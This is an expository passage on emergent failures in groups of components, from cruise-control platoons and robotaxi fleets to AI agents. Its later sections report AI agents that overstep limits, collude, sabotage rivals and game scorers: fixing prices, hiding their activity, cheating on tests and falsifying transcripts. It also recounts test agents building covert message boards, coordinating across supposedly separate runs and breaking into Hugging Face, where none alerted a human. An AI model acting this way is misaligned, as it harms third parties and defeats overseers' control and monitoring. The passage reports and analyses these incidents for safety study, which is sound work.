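with *j* the square root of −1. The line is string stable if |Γ(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency. Squaring both sides and cancelling terms leaves

ω² ≥ k₁(2 − k₁h² − 2k₂h)

This has to hold however small *ω* is, so the bracket must be zero or negative, which gives the condition *k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* ≥ 2. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2026) gives the same condition. The inequality in *ω* also shows that a car that fails the condition amplifies slow oscillations but still damps fast ones, so a tester who only taps the brakes briefly could conclude that the car is fine.

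### What happened in road tests

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each test car used its ACC to follow a lead car that changed speed in set patterns of steps, oscillations and short dips. Satellite receivers recorded both cars' positions and speeds over more than 1,200 miles. Manufacturers keep their control programs secret, so the team fitted the model above, with an added sensor delay, to each car at its closest and most distant following settings. All fourteen fitted models were string unstable.

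None of the fourteen sets of values came near the required minimum of 2. Without the delay, the left side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.89, and delay makes the condition harder to meet. For the full-size sedan at its closest setting, it is 0.59, and oscillations slower than about one every 23 seconds would grow.

The team then lined up seven of these sedans at their closest setting behind a lead car driving at 50 mph. The lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one in front, and the last dropped below 25 mph, where its ACC switches off and the driver has to take over. The 6 mph drop in speed grew to 25 mph over seven cars, an average factor of about 1.23 per car.

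The platoon run matters because a conclusion based on a fitted model could be an artefact of the fitting. The sedan's model was too optimistic, since in simulation the last car slowed only to about 33 mph. The results for the other six cars still depend on the fit, and their simulated platoons behaved very differently from one another. At its closest setting, a mid-size SUV fell below the sedan's 25 mph limit or ran out of gap in any platoon of more than about four cars, while a hybrid hatchback coped in platoons of up to 15.

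Other tests give similar results. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the ACC in cars on sale is not string stable. They attributed this to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds and found that even slight changes in road slope could trigger instability.

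A longer gap would help, but it takes up more road. With the sedan's gains unchanged and the delay ignored, *h* would have to rise from 0.8 to about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition. A car can also react to traffic further ahead. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024) describes a commercial car that reacts to the second car ahead as well as the first. This improved string stability by only about 10% but doubled the shortest time to a possible collision, which suggests that the manufacturer added the feature for safety.

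In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) fitted production cars with a research controller that receives data by radio from the car directly in front. The cars kept less than 3 metres apart as they pulled away together, so that more of them could get through a green light. With a fixed gap like this, disturbances grow from one car to the next. The team accepted this, treated the growth factor as a known property of the group, and limited the length of the platoon to stop the growth early. Each car adds one to the count it receives from the car ahead and passes the new count to the car behind. A car whose count exceeds the limit drops back to a gap that grows with speed.

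In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which a line of 25 cars with human drivers absorbed small disturbances. In their simulation, which used values that Gunter and colleagues fitted to 2018 cars, a line of cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) turned similar disturbances into six bands of stop-and-go traffic. Zhou, Jin and colleagues suggest that people do better because they vary their gaps, leaving disproportionately more room above a certain speed. But Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track turned steady traffic into a jam without any obstacle. The 2026 comparison gives a reason to doubt that uniform automated driving will smooth traffic by itself. It does not establish that human drivers are generally better at it, because the ACC cars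 were only simulated and people do not always damp disturbances.

Coupling between cars can also improve traffic flow. In a 2018 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, 21 cars on a circular track formed stop-and-go waves until one switched to a controller that kept a long time gap to the car ahead, after which traffic flowed noticeably more smoothly.

A test for string instability needs at least two cars, because a car driving alone has nothing to follow. If all the cars in a platoon are alike, testing one leader and one follower is enough, provided the test measures how much the follower amplifies slow oscillations as well as fast ones. A test that only checks whether the follower keeps a safe distance could pass all the cars that Gunter and colleagues found unstable.

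### Two incidents in a robotaxi fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs many copies of the same vehicle on the same streets, and two incidents in San Francisco show fleet-level problems. The evidence is weaker than for cruise control because it consists of the company's statements and news reports.

The first began on 28 July 2024 in a car park where Waymo's empty cars waited and recharged between rides. The cars started honking at one another, often at night and loudly enough to wake people in the neighbouring flats. GM Authority's *Many Sleepless Nights for SF Residents as Waymo Robotaxis Keep Honking* (2024) quotes a Waymo spokesperson, who explained that the company had recently added a feature to prevent low-speed collisions by making a car honk if another came too close while reversing towards it. The feature had worked well in the city, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it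 would happen so often in our own parking lots". NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the noise continued after at least two software updates.

The honking passes the interaction-off test, since nothing would trigger the horn of a car parked by itself. It is less clear whether the honking involved a feedback loop. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions, which would require one car's honk to make another car move or honk. As Waymo describes the feature, though, the horn responds to a reversing car, not to another horn. The noise may have been only the sum of many separate encounters in a crowded car park, each of which the software handled as its designers intended.

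Testing a single vehicle would not have exposed the problem and might even have been reassuring. If a tester reversed another car towards a Waymo, the Waymo would honk once and pass the test. The test would not show how often this happens when dozens of cars with the same feature manoeuvre around one another all night. A trial in a full car park should have shown this within hours, and a simulation that included the depot as well as the streets might have done so too.

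The second incident had more serious effects. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo cars were stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request remote confirmation that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many lights out at once, the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

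Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the size of its support team, but invented figures can show how the delay builds up. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive per minute and cars hardly wait. If the power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will stand at its junction for seven and a half minutes.

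The cars may never have come near one another, but each car's request for help lengthened the wait for the rest. If every car had its own person on call, there would be no backlog, although the traffic lights would still be out and the cars would still request help. Some robotaxis also physically blocked others, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing a street might mean moving particular cars first. The article argues that this is hard to do if remote support treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

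Waymo's account is not enough to classify the incident as a metastable failure like those in cloud services. Delayed cars added to the congestion, which might in turn have caused more requests for help. But nobody has published evidence that this loop sustained the backlog, and the power failure itself continued to cause requests.

No test with one car could have revealed the backlog. A single Waymo at a dark junction would request confirmation, get a prompt answer and drive on. Experience on the road was also misleading, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. A suitable test would have sent the support team simulated requests from the whole fleet at once, or compared the number of requests a large power cut could produce with the number the team could answer. Waymo has since begun giving its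 cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but another event that makes many cars request help at once could still overload the team.

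## Groups of AI agents

A bookseller's pricing program and a cruise controller each follow a short formula that an investigator can read. An AI agent has no such formula because its behaviour comes from training, so the practical way to learn how it responds to a message from another agent is to send it one. Agents also have more ways to affect each other than cars or routers do. They can write to one another in ordinary language and leave notes in shared files and web pages. Many of the agents in a system are likely to be copies of one model. Copies tend to do the same thing in the same situation, which from outside can look just like agents influencing one another.

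Interaction can also shape agents while they are still learning. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes how researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. Hiders scored when the seekers could see none of them, and seekers scored when they could see at least one. Neither team scored for touching the boxes and ramps in the play area. Over hundreds of millions of games, each team learned strategies that worked only because of what the other team had just learned. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach first. The seekers then found a way to ride on top of a box, which the designers had not expected the simulated physics to allow, and the hiders began locking every box in place.

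Those players could not write to one another and knew nothing outside the game. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways a group can fail when its agents can communicate and have wider knowledge. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to reach a settlement that would be better for all of them. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete or to work separately. Fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) points out that training agents to resist pressure from others may also make them pursue their own tasks too stubbornly, which makes conflict more likely.

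### Copies that choose alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of agents built on Claude models. In one, 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a computer game, and 18 created a branch (a named working copy of the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop".

This apparent coordination can arise without any interaction between the agents. If a single agent with this task chooses that name six times in ten, 30 agents that never interact will produce about 18 branches with it. Components that act alike because they are built alike, or because they face the same situation, show *correlated behaviour*. To test for it, one could run the 30 agents on unconnected machines and count the names again. Another of Anthropic's examples is close to this test. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents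 across several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs could not copy one another, so the title probably came from the model.

Correlated choices become a problem when agents share a resource. Eighteen agents can each create a branch with the same name in separate repositories, but a single repository can hold only one branch with that name. Anthropic found a more serious case when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents quickly set up background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

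At 30 requests a second, a single such program makes 108,000 requests an hour, so 2.4 million requests take about 22 program-hours. An agent with the queue to itself might send requests just as often and never be slowed down. The choice to ask so often is therefore correlated behaviour, and only the congestion depends on interaction. An engineer could change the model's habit of asking repeatedly, or change the queue so that it limits each agent's requests or lets the agents take turns. Anthropic suggests a common forum where agents agree on good practice, but adds that its success depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) instead compares groups in which every user has an agent with groups in which the users share one.

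The game-building experiments also produced a more familiar kind of miscoordination. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents submit each finished change as a *pull request*, which somebody then has to merge into the main version. Groups of 80 agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The share of merged requests fell steeply as the groups grew, so a trial with only ten agents would have given too favourable a picture of larger groups.

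Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their requests, but the typical agent did so by keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, changed little, and the games were bad in every case. An engineer could not have told from the merge rate alone whether agents were working together or avoiding one another.

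### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic also recreated the booksellers' situation with AI agents in place of fixed rules. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price is close to cost, because the cheapest seller takes the customers.

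When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. They were not instructed to collude in either version.

The first version is plainly collusion. The second is less clear, because matching prices have at least two innocent explanations. One is fierce competition, which also brings sellers to the same price, but just above cost. Judging this requires knowing how far the price stayed above wholesale, and Anthropic calls the result collusion without giving that margin. The other is that copies of one model with identical costs could arrive at the same price independently, just as 18 agents arrived at the same branch name. An experimenter could test whether the sellers are reacting to one another by putting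 a false price in one listing on the board. If the other sellers follow it, they are reacting to one another, and if they keep their prices, the match comes from the model.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 kinds of group failure. Within each scenario, they kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and varied only the conditions of interaction, such as who could message whom, whether one agent appeared to have authority, and what the incentives were. They used a fixed measure, external to the group of agents, to determine whether the failure had occurred.

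In reported experiments, AI agents frequently colluded and conformed across repeated trials and in a wide range of conditions, although nobody had instructed them to do either. Sellers gradually began keeping prices high without any way to communicate an agreement. When agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time, two of them could end up moving each other's jobs forward while the rest waited. Warnings often failed to prevent collusion when it still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment blocked it.

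The researchers designed these situations to allow each failure, with scarce resources or an opportunity for profit, so the frequencies do not show how often agents collude in ordinary use. They do give good reason to doubt that a rule in each agent's instructions will prevent collusion, since the researchers tried that remedy in the same setting.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic based its test for conflict on something it had observed in real use. It gave three copies of one model a machine each and told them to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, in three different languages. At the start, none of the agents knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with every model.

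All the models quickly took the others' work for deliberate obstruction. Agents became increasingly aggressive in sabotaging their rivals, disguising their own activity and protecting their own versions. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all agreed to a settlement. The fourth group was runs that were never resolved.

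| Model | Outcome of the 120 runs |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, in one way or another |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, mostly within two hours |

The figure for Mythos 5 records only final outcomes, so it leaves out damage done earlier in a run. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this before reaching a truce. A truce also did not guarantee that users got what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then gave up their own users' instructions.

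The conflict depends on interaction, because an agent working alone on any one of the three tasks would have had no other agent to conflict with. It is structured like the deadlock in the seat reservation system, except that these agents could respond in many ways, while deadlocked processes can only wait. The set-up was the same for every model but the outcomes were very different, so differences between the models must explain much of the variation. Whoever assigns the tasks could also prevent the conflict by checking beforehand that the tasks are compatible.

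### How a group settles on one answer

Sellers can profit from matching one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether agents would converge when they had nothing to gain. They randomly gave each agent in a simulated group one of two meaningless options. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the others' current choices, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), a news report on the version published in *Science Advances* that year.

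Let *m* be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone favours the first. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If *β* is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either option.

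Suppose that 30 out of 50 agents favour the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 3, an agent that chooses again has a 77% chance of picking the first option. This is higher than the present share of 60%, so the majority tends to grow. If *β* is 0.5, the chance is 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. When *m* is small, the formula is close to ½(1 + *βm*), while the present share is ½(1 + *m*), so the threshold is *β* = 1, as it was for the booksellers' combined multiplier.

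Complete agreement requires a stronger force. Even when all the other agents favour one option, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about 1/(1 + e²ᵝ). At a *β* of 3, this is about one in 400. A group of 50 will be unanimous most of the time, but a group of 1,000 will have two or three dissenters on average. The expected number of dissenters falls below one when *β* exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues give for full coordination.

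In most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, which limited how large a group could reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models are now old, so their specific limits are of little use for current systems. However, the more capable models generally had higher limits, which suggests that today's models could agree in even larger groups.

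This convergence is emergent, unlike the shared branch name. An agent that sees an even split has no reason to prefer either option, and the fitted curve gives each a probability of one half. The agreement comes from agents seeing one another's choices. Yet an engineer can measure the majority force with a single agent, by showing it invented lists of choices and recording its answers. Each list must contain as many choices as the planned group has agents, because the force changes with group size. The formula then predicts whether the group will converge, much as testing one car behind another predicts what a platoon will do.

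The experiment had no right answer, so it could not show whether agents follow a majority that is wrong. Anthropic came closer to testing this with groups of four agents. Each group chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

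When a group scores well below one half, its agents would probably also have chosen wrongly without any discussion, because most of what each one knew favoured the wrong option. If so, the discussion failed to correct the error but did not cause it, even though the low score may suggest that it did. Taking a vote before the discussion would show whether the agents already favoured the wrong option.

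Huang, Jiang and colleagues report a clearer case of conformity. In their group discussions, the majority's view prevailed over repeated rounds, although the moderator initially opposed it. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards once an agent with apparent authority favoured something else. The discussion changed the answer in both cases, so testing the moderator alone would have recorded only its first view.

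### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work without access to the internet or to other agents. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

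However, the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it as an improvised message board. An agent left the first note on 12 May, during training, asking whether others had a missing file. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June staff traced a security tool's alert to the board, but those on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

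OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examine the records for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the new board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had started. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

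Impossible exercises were a large part of the cause. There were 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not help them.

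OpenAI ran the tests without several safeguards. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have interfered with the tests. It also left out the system prompts, automatic reviews and other controls that it uses with its public models. The monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the working text it produces before it acts, did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company tuned the monitors in its investigation to the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred.

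Much of the behaviour on the board was clearly group behaviour. Agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would provide information for the rest. New habits also spread. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, which no other agent used. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes a further agent inspected it and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. The first two mailboxes look like correlated behaviour, while the response to the third shows a convention passing from one agent to another. Investigators could tell the difference only because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

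It is much less clear how strongly the group influenced what each agent was willing to do. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then read a message from another agent that set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. It treated the message as permission and continued. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a proposal to email a real person for access. No agent is known to have tried to alert a human.

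However, the 90% figure does not measure persuasion. Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those that found it may have needed little encouragement. Nearly all of them also ran on the same model and faced similar impossible tasks, so many might have made the same choice without reading what others had done. Participation rose from about 20% once an agent had confirmed the first working way in, which suggests some influence. But the confirmation gave other agents useful information as well as an example to follow, and an agent that found the same way in by itself might have used it too.

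Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the others. These counts are rough because the investigators had no time to check them in detail and the classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts while looking for ways to fool the scorer, although the cases that the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

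There is no comparison with agents that had the same model, tasks and safeguards but no message board. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compares teams with single agents, but on software and consulting tasks. The closest thing to such a comparison in this case was the accidental erasure of the first board, which interrupted the exchange of messages. The agents built another board within days, so their tendency to make one did not depend on the old messages. However, the erasure is weak evidence of how individual agents would have behaved without a board, because OpenAI also removed stolen credentials and paused the tests.

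Some of the behaviour occurred without a group. OpenAI found that an agent had cheated on a separate task by exploiting a flaw in its testing interface to copy the original program into its answer. The company also found that an agent could become more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Changing each agent's own set-up can therefore greatly change its behaviour, whatever effect the group has.

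Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even over a very long run. Anthropic's experiments give some reason for caution about such comparisons. When 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws, they found 266, while separate agents found 21. But the 45 agents processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both sets of agents covered, they found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text. Anderson replies that a real attack probably gains more from cooperation than a search does, because one agent's discovery can make another's next step possible. The agents on the board did use one another's discoveries in this way.

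OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together using tools meant for that purpose. If that is right, each copy of the model already tended to look for partners before the tests began, and the tests gave the copies a place to communicate. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed whether it trains its agents in the same way, so it is unclear whether the behaviour requires such training.

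## Anticipating harmful interactions before the system runs

OpenAI's staff learned that a package service could double as a message board only after agents had used it as one. Somebody might have spotted the danger earlier by checking a diagram of the system for anything that every agent could both read from and write to. Before a system runs, engineers can look for harmful interactions by listing how the components control one another, generating every short sequence of events, or modelling the load. None of these methods is certain to find every harmful interaction, partly because of limits that have been proved mathematically.

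### What no procedure can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The same argument, known as the *halting problem* when applied to stopping, applies to other behaviour. Suppose a perfect checker existed that takes the description of any system and outputs whether that system will ever sound its alarm. An engineer could then build a system that runs the checker on its own description and does the opposite. It sounds the alarm if the checker's output is "never", and otherwise stays silent forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

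The proof shows that no single method works for all systems, but particular cases can still be settled, as the two booksellers' case was with a single multiplication. The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. With finite memory, a program called a *model checker* can in principle go through every state the system can reach and look for a bad one. But ten components with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combinations, and every further component multiplies the number by ten. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote that the better checkers of the time could handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond, and fifteen such components have 10¹⁵ combinations.

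Designers often do not know how many components a system will have, because fleets grow, robots break down, and customers start more agents. They then need to know whether a property holds for every number of components, which means checking infinitely many systems. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) shows that no general procedure can do this. Roughly, the components can run a program together, with each one storing one cell of a computer's memory, so a larger group has more memory. Asking whether a group of some size ever finishes the program is then the same as asking whether the program ever stops, which is known to be undecidable.

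The difficulty arises even with very simple robots. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, studied a fixed number of robots on a ring with an unknown number of positions. The robots have no memory of past actions and cannot send messages. Each one looks at where the others are, then chooses a move and makes it. No procedure can decide in general whether such robots will reach a given arrangement, such as all of them on one spot. A procedure can decide whether they will always *avoid* a given arrangement if the robots that act at any moment look and move together. When each robot runs at its own pace, this too becomes undecidable, except for a restricted class of algorithms, because a robot may move based on an outdated look. The slow Enactor in the AWS outage similarly relied on an outdated check.

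Another limit is the amount of computation a prediction takes. A system is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its state after a million steps faster than by working through all of them. An analyst can predict such a system only by simulating it in full, which is the situation Bedau had in mind when he defined weak emergence.

### Coarser questions and proofs for every size

People rarely need to know everything about a system's future. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tested how much easier prediction becomes when less detail is required. They used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible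 rules.

For each rule, they grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with one symbol, and looked for a simpler rule that worked on the symbols. The simpler rule qualified only if running the original rule and then summarising the result gave the same answer as summarising first and then running the simpler rule. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells is written as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any solid stretch of 1s therefore shrinks from both ends until it disappears, at a time that is easy to predict. The coarse version has a third as many cells and takes a third as many steps, so it needs about a ninth of the computation.

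Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They did not know whether the other 16 have no such description or whether finding one only needed more computing power. The count somewhat overstates how useful the result is, because a description can be correct but nearly worthless. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible, and its simplest description records only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first step, which doesn't help predict what the rule does next. A coarse description is useful for anticipating harm only if the harm shows up in it. An operator can ignore the fate of individual requests when predicting whether a queue will clear, but not when predicting whether one customer's data will reach another.

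The other response to the impossibility results is to restrict the kind of system. Kouvaros and Lomuscio looked for a *cut-off*, a swarm size at which adding more components no longer changes whether a property holds. Checking a few small swarms is then enough to determine whether the property holds for swarms of every size.

The main example in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) is the alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping a swarm of robots within radio range of one another. A robot drives straight ahead while enough others are in range and turns back when too few are. Once enough are in range again, it turns left or right at random and drives on. Kouvaros and Lomuscio put these robots on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap round and checked whether every robot would keep regaining contact for as long as the swarm ran. They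 found that this held for two robots but not for three.

In the failing case, all three robots start on the same square, and by chance two go east and one goes west. After one step, the third robot is two squares from the others, but the radios reach only one square. The two that went east are still in radio contact with each other, so they keep going. The third turns round and follows them, but all the robots move at the same speed, so it never catches up, even though every robot obeys its rule correctly.

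The tool took about nine minutes to establish that the cut-off is three robots, so the same failure is possible in every swarm of three or more. No amount of direct checking could have shown this. Direct checking took 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, and it ran out of time at seven.

The proof shows that failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. The model assumes identical robots that move in step on a small grid, and it leaves out collision avoidance. Real robots differ slightly in speed, so a lost one might catch up. The search for a cut-off may never end, because some swarms have none. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote that their conditions covered "only a small fraction of all possible swarm systems".

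In a second study, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio called a behaviour emergent if every swarm above a certain size shows it. For the class of swarms they describe, their procedure always finishes and gives a size beyond which adding robots cannot change whether the swarm shows the behaviour. For the Beta algorithm, another rule for gathering robots, that size was 16. A swarm of 16 cannot be relied on to settle into one permanent cluster, so neither can any larger swarm. The method is complete but demanding, because it still requires checking a swarm of 16, and the checker in the alpha study ran out of time at seven robots.

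In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extend this work to robots that act partly at random. They found that the general question is undecidable there too, and offer a procedure that answers it in some cases. All these proofs need a finite description of each component, which a robot's controller may have but a language model in practice does not. They also cover only the properties that an analyst has specified, so someone has to suspect that robots might lose contact before a model checker can confirm it.

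### Hazard analysis of control and feedback

Hazard analysis asks for less mathematics and covers more kinds of system. In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, the analyst starts from the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of which component controls which. The next step is to list every control action, together with the feedback that the controller relies on when it decides to act. For each action, the analyst then asks four questions:

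- What if the action does not happen when it should?
- What if it happens in the wrong circumstances?
- What if it comes too early, too late or out of order?
- What if it stops too soon or goes on too long?

When there are many components, "the wrong circumstances" include whatever the others are doing at that moment. Suppose twelve drones search a forest for a missing person. A coordinating program gives each of them a strip of ground, and the base has two landing pads. A first pass might produce this list:

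| Control action | Feedback it relies on | Unsafe combination |
|---|---|---|
| A drone returns to base | Its own battery level | Drones that took off together run low together, and the pads are full |
| A drone takes over a neighbour's strip | The neighbour's message that it is leaving | Two drones take over the same strip and meet above it, or each leaves it to the other |
| A drone climbs to avoid another | The other's reported position | Both climb and remain on a collision course |
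| The coordinator assigns a strip | Position reports from the drones | A report arrives late, and the strip goes to a drone already on its way home |

Each of these actions is sensible for a single drone, but the first combination could be serious. Suppose twelve drones turn for home together with ten minutes of battery left, and the flight back takes three. They arrive with seven minutes to spare. If landing, changing the battery and taking off again occupies a pad for three minutes, the two pads can accept drones at zero, three and six minutes after the group arrives. Six drones land, and the other six run out of power in the air. A test flight with one drone, or with six, would not have revealed the problem. Staggering the take-offs would prevent it, and so would making each drone reserve a pad before its battery runs low.

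The analyst could find this hazard only because the diagram included the landing pads as well as the drones and the coordinator. An engineer at OpenAI might similarly have left out a connection by drawing the package service as something that sends software to the agents, with no arrow back. STPA is good for working out what can go wrong along a connection the analyst has drawn, but it depends on somebody suspecting that the connection exists.

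The list should also include components that fail only partly. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes a study by Winfield and Nembrini of swarms that used the alpha algorithm. The swarm tolerates the complete loss of a robot well because it has many interchangeable robots and no leader. A partial failure caused more trouble. Under the algorithm's rule, a robot with dead motors and a working radio still counts as a neighbour, so it may hold nearby robots in place, whereas a robot that has failed completely drops out of their calculations.

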